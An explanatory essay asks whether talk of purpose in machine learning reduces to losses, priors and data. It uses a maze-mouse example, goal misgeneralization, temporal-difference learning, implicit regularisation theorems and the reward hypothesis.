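# Whether talk of telos in machine learning adds anything beyond objectives and inductive biases

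## What telos, objective and inductive bias mean

Telos is a Greek word for a thing's purpose, meaning what it is for or what it pursues. Aristotle held that an acorn has a telos of its own, to become an oak tree, while a fork has a purpose only because people eat with it. Explaining nature by purposes fell out of favour in the modern era, but biologists still use the vocabulary, and it has lately returned in machine learning, where computers improve at a task from examples or from trial and error.

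Machine-learning systems usually learn by adjusting themselves to lower or raise some number. Some researchers think training should also give a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) a purpose. The natural reply is that a purpose precise enough to train on is already such a number, or another standard ingredient of learning under a different name. Whether that is right depends on what the ingredients are and on the meaning of "purpose", a word people use in at least four senses.

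### One step of training

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a simulated mouse at the centre of a grid, with a block of cheese to its left or its right. Suppose a very small network steers the mouse. The network has a single adjustable number, or parameter, w, and moves the mouse towards the cheese with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is one half when w = 0.

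The data are examples of the right move, such as going left when the cheese is on the left. The loss is a number that the training program computes from the network's output and that the learning procedure is designed to reduce. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right move, here −log(½), or 0.69. The gradient is how fast the loss would change if w rose slightly. Here it is −0.5, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. The update moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 1, w becomes 0.5, the probability of moving towards the cheese rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Training a real network repeats the same kind of step many times, with millions or billions of parameters.

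A loss like this one is pointwise, meaning that it scores each output separately and then averages the scores. Often, though, nobody can supply the right move. In a large maze the designer may know only that reaching the cheese is good. Reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that deals with such cases, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. After each step comes a reward, a number that might be 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Training raises the expected sum of the rewards, usually after shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ:

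expected return = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The quicker route scores higher, although no one wrote a rule about speed.

Training now uses gradient ascent instead of descent. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ + α∇J(θ), where J is the expected return and α is the learning rate. *Contextual Decision Trees* (2022) describes this gradient method for improving a policy. Putting a minus sign in front of J turns it into a loss, but not a pointwise one, because the reward at the cheese depends on the whole trajectory through the maze rather than on any single turn. "Objective" is the broader term for any quantity the designers set training up to improve, pointwise or not.

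### Prior and inductive bias

Data and an objective seldom settle what a network learns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a small example. Fit a long polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, to points that lie on a straight line. Many settings of the coefficients pass through every point, and they disagree about everything in between. Now add a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

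loss = −log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here γ is a penalty rate, not a discount factor. The higher terms now increase the penalty without improving the fit, so training settles on the straight line.

The penalty acts as a prior, a weighting over possible models that is fixed before the data arrive. Inductive bias is broader and includes everything that makes a learner prefer one solution to another when both fit the data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). In a neural network, much of this bias is not an explicit weighting. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces it to the architecture, the starting weights, the optimisation algorithm, the training procedure,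 the rule for stopping early, the penalties and the choice of loss. Counting the loss as part of the bias makes it hard to sort every influence on training into loss, prior or data, because the categories overlap.

When two goals earn the same reward in training, inductive bias can decide which one a network learns. If a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-right corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" earn exactly the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on randomly generated mazes of this sort, then placed the cheese at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and navigated competently to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skill in new mazes but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

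A few exceptions in the training data may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and seeking the cheese and seeking the corner call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training mazes. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops near the best possible average, say within ε of it, so it can stop at the corner-seeker whenever α is no larger than ε. In their version of the maze, standard training kept producing corner-seekers until the cheese lay away from the corner in roughly 10% of mazes. In a variant where the false target was a dish instead of a corner, 1% was enough, so the threshold depends on the environment.

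### Four things that "telos" can mean

One way to identify the mouse's telos is to look at what its developers intended. *Learning by Design* (2021), a guide to documenting machine-learning projects, starts from a "high-level objective", which it treats as a declaration of the developers' intent and not necessarily as a technical description. On this reading, the mouse's telos is to reach the cheese, wherever it is. But Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the corner to see whether the mouse would go wrong, so what they wanted from the experiment differed from what they rewarded.

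A second answer is based on the history of a trait or circuit. Its selected function is the effect that led evolution or learning to keep it. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained and found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer track the position of the cheese. If training kept those channels because locating cheese helped earn reward, then locating cheese is their function, whatever the mouse as a whole does.

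The telos may instead be what the system itself pursues. For MacDermott and colleagues, behaviour is goal-directed, with respect to some way of scoring outcomes, to the extent that assuming the system optimises that score predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, the mouse described by Langosco and colleagues pursues the corner. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, would not say that every trained system pursues something. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but that supervised learning, which works from labelled examples, does not.

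Pursued goals are also hard to identify. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a cheese-seeking mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits the system. A system may also pursue more than one goal. The network that Mini and colleagues studied heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Three distances in the maze predict where it will go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

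Finally, a telic signal is any training signal that its proposers present as conveying a purpose and not merely scoring outputs. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) builds one from "telic states", which are classes of probability distributions over an agent's experience. The agent learns by reducing the statistical distance between its policy and the desired telic states. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) wants agents to derive their own objectives, as people do, instead of receiving them from outside, as in standard reinforcement learning.

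These four can easily differ. Suppose the trainers had used a telic-state signal, with runs that end at the cheese as the desired class. While the cheese sits in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse produces exactly such runs, so the signal corrects nothing. "The telos of this network is to reach the cheese" is then true of the designers and of the signal, probably true of the eleven channels, and false of the mouse. In another maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training rewards only the chests, and key-collecting persists because keys open them. Yet a mouse trained where keys were scarce may gather far more than it can use when keys are plentiful. The function of its key-collecting is to open chests, but the mouse is now pursuing something else.

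It is often unclear which of the four a writer has in mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask what telos an AI system has and list three candidates without choosing between them: one derived from its designers' intentions, one concerned with whatever counts as survival for the system, and one belonging to the humans and the machine together.

### How biologists handle goals

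Biology has faced this difficulty for much longer. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word teleonomy for the goal-directedness of living things, to distinguish it from discredited forms of teleology such as the idea that evolution itself follows a plan. On this account, natural selection has no goal, but the organisms it produces behave as if they had goals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha reviews what became of the idea and separates goals from functions, much as the key-collecting mouse example requires. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day in response to light, so their goal seems to be steady light, but selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

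Okasha then asks how to interpret a statement like "the swallow flies south to reach warmer climes". It may be literally true. It may reflect an anthropomorphic bias, a human habit of seeing intentions, which science should drop. Or it may be a heuristic that helps biologists understand the animal even if it is not strictly true.

His provisional verdict depends on the setting. He doubts that all the processes people call goal-directed, from a tadpole's development to a salmon's journey home, share one objective property. He thinks the criterion cybernetics proposed, reaching an end despite disturbances, doesn't pick out the right processes. A better candidate is an inner state that represents the end and helps bring it about.

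He is more confident about animals, some of which probably act on such representations while others only seem to. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in view when they make long detours towards prey they can no longer see, although the detours look like planning. Okasha defends evolutionary biologists' practice of describing an organism as "trying" to maximise its fitness as a heuristic with a real basis, since an organism's traits mostly serve one overall end. The heuristic fails when they don't, as in an ant whose parasite makes it climb a blade of grass each evening, where a sheep may eat it.

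Any of the three readings could apply to the mouse. Its network may represent the corner and use that representation to steer. It may, like the spider, follow a rule about walls and turns that doesn't represent a corner. Or "it wants the corner" may simply be a good way to predict where it will go.

### Two kinds of reduction

Someone who says that a telic signal is "just a loss" may be claiming either reduction in specification or reduction in explanation. Reduction in specification holds when everything the signal conveys to the learner can be written as a loss, a prior or data. We can test this by giving the rewritten version to a programmer who has never heard of the purpose and checking whether the training run comes out the same. Reduction in explanation is more demanding, and holds when knowing the loss, the prior and the data lets us predict whatever we could predict from a description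 of the purpose.

A signal can pass the first test and fail the second. The whole recipe for the corner-trained mouse is a reward of 1 at the cheese, a supply of mazes with cheese in the corner, a network and a training procedure, with no separate purpose to add. Yet someone who has the recipe and learns that the cheese will be at the bottom left tomorrow cannot tell from it where the mouse will go. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner both fit the training data, and the argument from Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows only that a corner-seeker is possible. The inductive bias of the network and its training decides which policy the mouse learns, but nobody has written that bias down in a form that yields the answer. A bystander who has watched the mouse in a few new mazes and says it is after the corner can immediately predict where it will go.

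A defender of reduction can fairly object to this comparison. The recipe and the random numbers used in the training run together determine the outcome, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun the training and look. The bystander has also seen how the mouse behaves in mazes outside its training, which is evidence the recipe does not contain. Much of the disagreement about telos is about how strong this objection is.

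For any telic signal, we can ask whether it reduces to objectives and inductive biases in specification and, if it does, whether it also reduces to them in explanation. If the explanation falls short, the harder question is whether purpose words refer to something real in the trained system, such as a selected function or a goal that persists when circumstances change, or only stand in for a better account of inductive bias that we don't yet have.

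## The argument that purpose reduces to loss, prior and data

A sceptic can argue that every telic signal reduces to familiar ingredients without examining a single one. The argument goes like this.

1. Training is a procedure that takes in data and returns a network.
2. Anything that makes a difference to the network it returns is in the data, in the loss or elsewhere in the procedure.
3. A telic signal that works makes a difference to the network.
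4. So a telic signal that works is part of the data, the loss or the rest of the procedure.

The first premise is close to a definition. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) describes a learning algorithm as taking in a set of data and producing a hypothesis. For reinforcement learning, "data" must be broadened slightly to include the simulated maze, because the mouse's own moves determine which parts of the maze it sees.

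A thought experiment supports the second premise. If we train the mouse twice with the same mazes, starting weights, code and random numbers, both runs end with the same weights, apart from hardware rounding differences. If we then add a telic signal to one run and its weights come out different, something in the program or its inputs was different, and a patient engineer could find it.

The third premise sets aside signals that never reach the computer. If the trainers agree that the mouse is for finding cheese but don't change the code, the two runs still match. If they type "find the cheese" into the mouse's observations, they have changed the data.

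The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. How much it proves depends on what "the rest of the procedure" covers.

### When the conclusion is empty

Sceptics usually call the rest of the procedure a "prior" or "inductive bias", terms that sound more informative. Later arguments that learners need a bias mostly follow Mitchell's, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out. Turney uses "bias" for everything besides the data that affects the result, including the language in which a learner expresses its hypotheses and the way it searches through them. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, go further and count agreement with the examples as a bias, which makes the loss a bias too.

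The claim that "every telic signal is either data or inductive bias" cannot be false on definitions this wide. Suppose a programmer watches the mouse train and changes some weights by hand whenever she sees it drifting towards the corner, because she knows what the mouse is for. It is hard to think of a more direct way for a purpose to enter training. Her edits are not training data, so by Turney's definition they count as bias, as would anything else she did that wasn't data. The sceptic learns nothing about purposes by classifying them this way.

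The argument is still useful because it requires anyone who proposes a telic signal to say where in the program it enters. It also leaves room for purposes as a convenient level of description, as a remark by Gordon and desJardins suggests. They discuss systems that revise their own bias as they learn, and concede that such a system is "itself just another bias". They keep the levels separate anyway, because a bias buried inside the search code is hard to correct later. In their example, an expert knows which 50 of 200 features matter. If the system has a separate place for such knowledge, the expert can simply tag those 50 features. Otherwise, somebody has to edit the code or tag the relevant hypotheses individually. A defender of telos could likewise say that purposes are nothing beyond the procedure, but that engineers do better work if they keep them separate, which is a testable claim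 about engineering.

A sceptic who wants to make a substantive claim can use a narrower definition of bias. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) measures it as the information needed, beyond what the training data provide, to pick out the models in a stated space that generalise well. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 1,024 of the networks that fit the corner mazes also finds cheese elsewhere. Picking out the good ones then takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a measurement could refute the claim that a particular telic signal supplies 8 of them. But the number depends heavily on the chosen space of models, and it would not distinguish a purpose from any other helpful hint.

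The word "loss" can become just as empty, because any behaviour minimises some loss. For a mouse that walks in circles, we can define a loss that is 0 for exactly its weights and 1 for all others. Vardi and Shamir (2020) mention a trick of this kind in a footnote to *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, as a trivial solution to exclude. Such a loss doesn't help predict what the mouse will do, since nobody can write it down until training has finished. It also doesn't support the view that minimising a loss is a sign of purpose, because a stone lying still minimises one too.

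### A fixed loss plus a fixed regulariser

The sceptic's position is testable only if the sceptic commits to a loss and a prior in advance. The boldest version claims that training always minimises a fixed loss plus a fixed regulariser, which is a penalty that depends only on the network's weights. Wilson's penalty on the higher terms of a polynomial is a regulariser written by the designer, but the bold claim is that training behaves as if there were one even when nobody has written it. If so, anyone who knew this hidden regulariser could predict whether training would produce a cheese-seeking network or a corner-seeking one, and purposes would reduce to loss, prior and data in explanation as well as in specification.

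Simple models support this. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. If the weights start at (0, 0), each gradient step adds some multiple of the inputs (1, 2), so training can only end at (1, 2). This is the point on the line closest to zero, so gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit, even though the loss doesn't reward small weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists other known cases. For instance, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on certain common losses tends towards the boundary with the widest margin on either side.

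Vardi and Shamir studied whether a regulariser can describe which solution training reaches in one of the smallest nonlinear networks, a single rectified linear unit (ReLU). This neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They assume a squared-error loss, weights that start at zero, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They consider the datasets on which training reaches zero loss. Suppose there is a regulariser R, depending only on the weights, such that training always ends at a zero-loss solution with the lowest possible R. They prove that, for a neuron with three or more inputs, R must have the same value everywhere except perhaps at zero. Such an R gives no information about which nonzero solution training will reach.

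The proof starts from a dataset of three examples:

- inputs (3, −1, 0), target 16
- inputs (4, 2, 0), target 18
- inputs (0, k, k), target 0

Here k is a number that the experimenter chooses. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s of zero or below. The first example gives 15 + 1 = 16 and the second gives 20 − 2 = 18. In the third, the sum is k(s − 1), which is never positive, so the neuron outputs 0. Of these solutions, the one with s = 0 has the smallest weights. Where training actually ends depends on k:

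| k | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training, when k is above zero, the neuron's output on the third example is positive although the target is 0, so gradient descent lowers the third weight. Eventually the sum inside the neuron turns negative, the output becomes 0, and both the error and the gradient vanish. The third weight then stops changing, and a larger k means it has moved further by that point.

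All of these end points fit the data for every k. A regulariser R that explained the outcomes would therefore have to give them all its lowest value. Vardi and Shamir then rotate and rescale the data, which rotates and rescales the end points, and this forces R to be equal at more and more points until it is constant.

Strictly, the theorem is about which zero-loss solution training reaches, but it also covers minimising a loss L plus a regulariser R. If some weights minimise L + R and have L = 0, no other zero-loss weights can have a lower R, because their L + R would be lower too.

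The paper also gives the sceptic some support. The neuron's final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest weights that fit the data perfectly, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. This bound holds because the weights start at zero and their distance from the shortest perfect solution never grows during training. In the example with k = 5, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest. The rule of thumb that training leads to small weights therefore works well for this neuron, although it is not an exact law.

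A looser law might also hold for most datasets but not all. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, make this point about the single-neuron theorem and then test one candidate, a preference for weight matrices of low rank (few independent rows). They train a two-layer ReLU network with two neurons in each layer on two examples whose inputs point more than 90 degrees apart. A network whose first layer has rank 1 can fit both examples perfectly, but when gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first layer ends with rank 2. Two inputs drawn at random from a circle are more than 90 degrees apart half the time. However, sufficiently deep networks do tend towards low rank in several realistic settings.

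In practice, the result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW or Shampoo to recognise handwritten digits in three successive tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Shampoo, which takes some account of how a change in one weight alters the gradient on another, produced networks that forgot less of the earlier tasks. These networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions, even when all three optimisers started from the same weights.

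*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds a less visible effect in financial forecasting, where optimisers with statistically indistinguishable test errors learn different functions. Its subtitle describes the optimiser as an "implicit prior". These experiments are weaker evidence against the bold claim than the single-neuron theorem, because each optimiser might have a hidden regulariser. They do show that the loss, explicit penalties and data don't fully determine the learned function. Calling whatever else determines it a prior means returning to the wide definition of the term.

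### A learning rule that follows no gradient

The bold claim also assumes that training moves downhill on some loss. One of the basic rules of reinforcement learning doesn't. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates the value of each situation, which is the return that the agent can expect from there on. Suppose the mouse moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. With one stored value per situation, the update is

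V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward that has just arrived and the discounted estimate for the next situation. When a network computes the values, the rule multiplies the bracket by the gradient of V(s) and adjusts the network's parameters accordingly.

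The TD update resembles gradient descent on the square of the bracket but leaves out part of the gradient. As Lee and He (2019) explain in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, changing the parameters changes V(s′) as well as V(s), and TD omits the term for the change in V(s′). This omission is practical because an unbiased estimate of the full gradient requires two independent samples of what happens next from the same situation, and ordinary experience supplies only one.

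The omitted term might seem to make TD a gradient step on some other loss. A small example rules this out. Suppose the mouse goes round three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A, through one-way doors. Each room has one parameter, its own estimated value, which we can call a, b or c. The discount factor is 0.9. The mouse spends a third of its time in each room, so the average updates, apart from the learning rate, are

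Δa = ⅓(r_A + 0.9b − a)

Δb = ⅓(r_B + 0.9c − b)

Δc = ⅓(r_C + 0.9a − c)

If these updates pointed straight downhill on some smooth loss L, Δa would equal −∂L/∂a and Δb would equal −∂L/∂b. Differentiating Δa with respect to b would then give the same answer as differentiating Δb with respect to a, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. But the first is 0.3 and the second is 0, so there is no such L. If there were, a hiker who walked round a square with sides of length 1 in the plane of a and b would return to the starting point 0.3 higher or lower, which is impossible.

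The one-way doors cause this. If the doors open both ways and the mouse picks a direction at random, both derivatives are 0.15 and the obstacle disappears. More generally, Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that if a policy is reversible, the average TD update is exactly a gradient step on a measure of error, even when a neural network computes the values. A policy is reversible if, in the long run, the agent goes from s to s′ exactly as often as it goes from s′ to s. Whether the same code performs gradient descent can therefore depend on the building the mouse is in.

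Even where the loss exists, a designer might not have chosen it. It weights errors in the values by 1 − γ and errors in the differences between successive values by γ, so at a discount factor γ of 0.9, the differences have nine times the weight. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) applies Ollivier's result to navigation among walls, where high values spread across the walls and the network overestimated a corridor that should have been worth almost nothing.

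### Progress without a loss to follow

TD still finds the right values in the one-way loop. In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) explain why this happens when value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. Their theorem assumes that the agent does not move in a strict cycle, but they note that this assumption isn't crucial, and we can check the three rooms directly.

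Let x, y and z be the errors in a, b and c. With the same two ingredients as Ollivier's loss, the total error is

f = ⅓(x² + y² + z²) − 0.3(xy + yz + zx)

Half the slope of f in the direction of a is ⅓x − 0.15y − 0.15z. TD moves a downwards by ⅓x − 0.3y. It puts the whole 0.3 weight on the next room, y, while the gradient splits that weight equally between the next room and the previous one, z. Liu and Olshevsky call an update like this a splitting of the gradient.

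Suppose that a is too high by 1 while b and c are right. TD lowers a at a rate of ⅓, leaves b unchanged, and raises c at a rate of 0.3 because room C leads to room A, whose estimate is too high. Moving downhill on f would also lower a at a rate of ⅓, but it would raise b and c at a rate of 0.15 each. The two directions differ but make equal progress towards the correct values, in the sense that they have the same inner product with the direction to the solution. Liu and Olshevsky prove that this is true wherever the estimates start.

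The squared distance to the correct values, x² + y² + z², therefore keeps falling if the steps are small enough, even though c has just got worse. TD does not follow the gradient of this quantity, which would change only a. Nobody could compute that gradient during training anyway, since it requires the correct values, which the mouse has yet to learn.

Mathematicians call a quantity of this sort a Lyapunov function. In *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, Karmakar (2020) defines it as a function that is never negative, is zero at the points where the rule settles, and decreases everywhere else in the direction the rule moves. Karmakar also describes the Robbins–Monro algorithm, which searches for the point where a function equals zero rather than the point where a function is lowest. TD does the same, since it settles where its average update is zero.

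The sceptic can still try to recover a loss by holding γV(s′) constant during each update. As Lee and He point out, TD then takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared error before recalculating γV(s′). But this gives a different loss at every step, so the claim about a fixed loss still fails.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, offer a more ambitious rescue. They show that a wide class of rules that lower some number over time, even with temporary setbacks, have the form

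Δθ = −M⁻¹∇L

where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. Such a matrix redefines distance in the space of parameters and so changes which direction counts as steepest. In the three rooms, L could be the squared distance to the correct values. The difficulty is where M comes from. Shoji and colleagues construct it at each point from the gradient of L and the update itself, so we have to know what the rule does before we can write M down. Their result is less trivial than a loss that is 0 only at the answer, because it excludes rules that make no progress on anything. But it describes the updates after the fact and would not have predicted them.

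### One change, three descriptions

A single change to training can often be described as a change to the loss, the prior or the data, although the argument so far has treated the three as separate.

The mouse from earlier has one parameter, w, and moves towards the cheese with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its loss on one example of the right move is −log p. Training on this loss alone would push w up without limit, because a larger w always lowers the loss. Engineers often add a penalty such as w²/2, which they call weight decay. The sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest at w = 0.40, where p = 0.60.

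A statistician could get the same answer with a prior. Suppose she believes, before seeing any data, that w follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Its height at w is proportional to e^(−w²/2). By Bayes' rule, the probability of w after seeing the example is proportional to

p × e^(−w²/2)

The negative logarithm of this is −log p + w²/2, plus a constant, so the most probable w minimises the engineer's penalised loss. More generally, a Gaussian prior with variance v corresponds to a penalty of w²/(2v). Wilson's polynomial penalty also corresponds to a Gaussian prior, with smaller variance for the higher terms.

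If the mouse sees the same example twice, the total becomes −2 log p + w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0.67, where the probability is 0.66. Repeating the example changes the data, but keeping one copy and doubling its weight in the loss gives the same total. Dividing that total by two gives −log p + w²/4, which is lowest at the same w. This is the original loss on a single example with a prior of variance 2 instead of 1, so broadening the prior also produces the same mouse.

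These equivalences hold for the location of the minimum, but not necessarily for the path training takes to it. For instance, two copies of an example may be used at different points in training, whereas a single example with double weight is used all at once. With the optimisers that Pascanu and colleagues compared, different paths can lead to different solutions.

Loss, prior and data also overlap in larger systems. In Ollivier's loss for TD, each room's error counts in proportion to how often the mouse visits that room, so the data determine the weights in the loss. Trainers sometimes add mirror images of their examples to the data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) classes this as a kind of inductive bias, because the trainer has to know beforehand which alterations make sense.

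The question of whether a telic signal is "really" a loss or a prior may therefore have no answer. Reduction in specification doesn't need one, since it requires only one exact translation. But a successful translation shows little about the signal, because other translations may be equally good.

### Why the failures are no help to telos

The strong reduction is false because training does not always minimise a fixed loss plus a fixed regulariser, and some learning rules follow no gradient. A defender of telos might therefore suggest that purpose is the part of training that the sceptic's formula leaves out.

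None of these failures involves a purpose, however. The single neuron's third weight stops moving because an output has reached zero. TD has no gradient in the three rooms because the doors open only one way. Unlocking the doors turns TD into gradient descent, even though the designers want the same thing from the mouse as before. If the doors are locked again and the cheese is replaced with random rewards, TD follows no gradient, even though nobody has any purpose in mind. TD's reference to the next situation doesn't mean that it aims at the future, because it uses only an estimate that the mouse already has, and it uses that estimate in the same way when the doors open in both directions.

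A programmer who had never heard of the cheese could run any of these procedures from a few lines of code. The weak reduction therefore holds as a claim about specification, but it is incomplete as a claim about explanation because we still can't tell from the recipe whether the mouse will seek the cheese or the corner. This is a limit on prediction, and weather forecasting has a limit of the same kind.

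The sceptic's argument also starts from a telic signal that someone has already programmed. It does not show that every purpose can be programmed, and reward functions, for example, are limited in what they can express.

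## Whether every purpose can be written as a reward

The best-known claim that rewards can express every purpose is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, it holds that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward that the learner receives over time. A scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers. The hypothesis does not depend on how the learner raises the sum, whether by following a gradient or otherwise.

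If Sutton is right, any purpose can be expressed as maximizing expected return in reinforcement learning. If he is wrong, some purposes can't be expressed as a reward, and a defender of telos could argue from them that the concept adds something beyond objectives.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues make the vague phrase "well thought of" precise enough for a proof. They treat a purpose as a ranking of lotteries over trajectories. One lottery might give the mouse a 50% chance of reaching the cheese in 15 steps and a 50% chance of never reaching it. Each policy produces a lottery, and a reward captures the purpose if the policies with better lotteries are also the ones with higher expected returns. The reward can depend only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward), but the discount factor may vary from step to step. Such a reward exists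 exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

### Five conditions on a purpose

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues point to the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. Incomparable options are not the same as equally good ones. If a judge thought a just sentence and a merciful one equally good, a slight improvement to either would make it the better one, but a judge who cannot compare them may still be undecided after the improvement.

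Transitivity rules out cycles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Suppose three designers decide by majority vote what a robot is for. One ranks the possible outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no reward can match all three majority preferences.

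According to the independence axiom, mixing the same alternative into two lotteries must not change which is better. A limit on an average can violate this axiom. Suppose a mouse should gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of meeting a cat to at most 10%. The kitchen offers 10 crumbs at a risk of 20%, and the pantry offers 4 crumbs at 10%. The pantry is better because the kitchen exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the mouse goes out or stays safely at home with nothing. The kitchen plan then yields an average of 5 crumbs at a risk of 10%, and the pantry plan yields 2 crumbs at 5%, so the kitchen is better.

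Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities violate this. Suppose avoiding injury always comes first for the mouse, and cheese matters only between equally safe options. Let A be cheese without injury, B neither cheese nor injury, and C injury. Any gamble with the slightest chance of C is worse than B, while A for certain is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites such "lexicographic" orderings as something a scalar cannot represent. This matters less in practice, because a large enough penalty for injury correctly ranks any finite list of policies with known risks, though no single penalty works for every conceivable risk.

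Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same first step t in front of two trajectories can shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but cannot reverse it. Equivalently, the value of t followed by a trajectory h is r(t) + γ(t) × (value of h). A purpose breaks this axiom when an earlier step changes which later step is better. For example, "take the same action in both rooms" breaks it because the better action in the second room is whichever one was taken in the first.

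### The same action in both rooms

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, and Alice succeeds if all of them earn more than any other policy. She cannot always succeed. In a grid world, for example, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" when any direction will do. Nor can a Markov reward express their two-state task that requires a different action in each state. The same is true if the two actions must match, which is easy to check by hand.

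Suppose the mouse visits room 1 and then room 2. In each room it pulls a left or a right lever, which has no effect on where it goes next. Alice accepts left-left and right-right. Let L₁ be the reward for the left lever in room 1, R₂ the reward for the right lever in room 2, and so on. The four policies have these values:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| left-left | L₁ + γL₂ |
| right-right | R₁ + γR₂ |
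| left-right | L₁ + γR₂ |
| right-left | R₁ + γL₂ |

The values of left-left and right-right add up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂), and so do the values of left-right and right-left. If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, their total would be larger, so Alice can't achieve this with any choice of numbers. If she makes the matching policies equally good and no policy is better, the mixed policies are just as good.

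Tasks that no Markov reward can express also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and under nearly every condition they tried, they found sets that no Markov reward expresses. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer of the sets were expressible. They also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

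Alice can repair her reward by letting it depend on the earlier action. The new reward is 1 in room 2 if the lever matches the one the mouse pulled in room 1, and 0 otherwise. The matching policies are now worth γ and the mixed ones 0. The reward is still a single number, and training still maximises its expected sum. If she also added the previous lever to the mouse's observations, the repaired reward would depend only on the current step.

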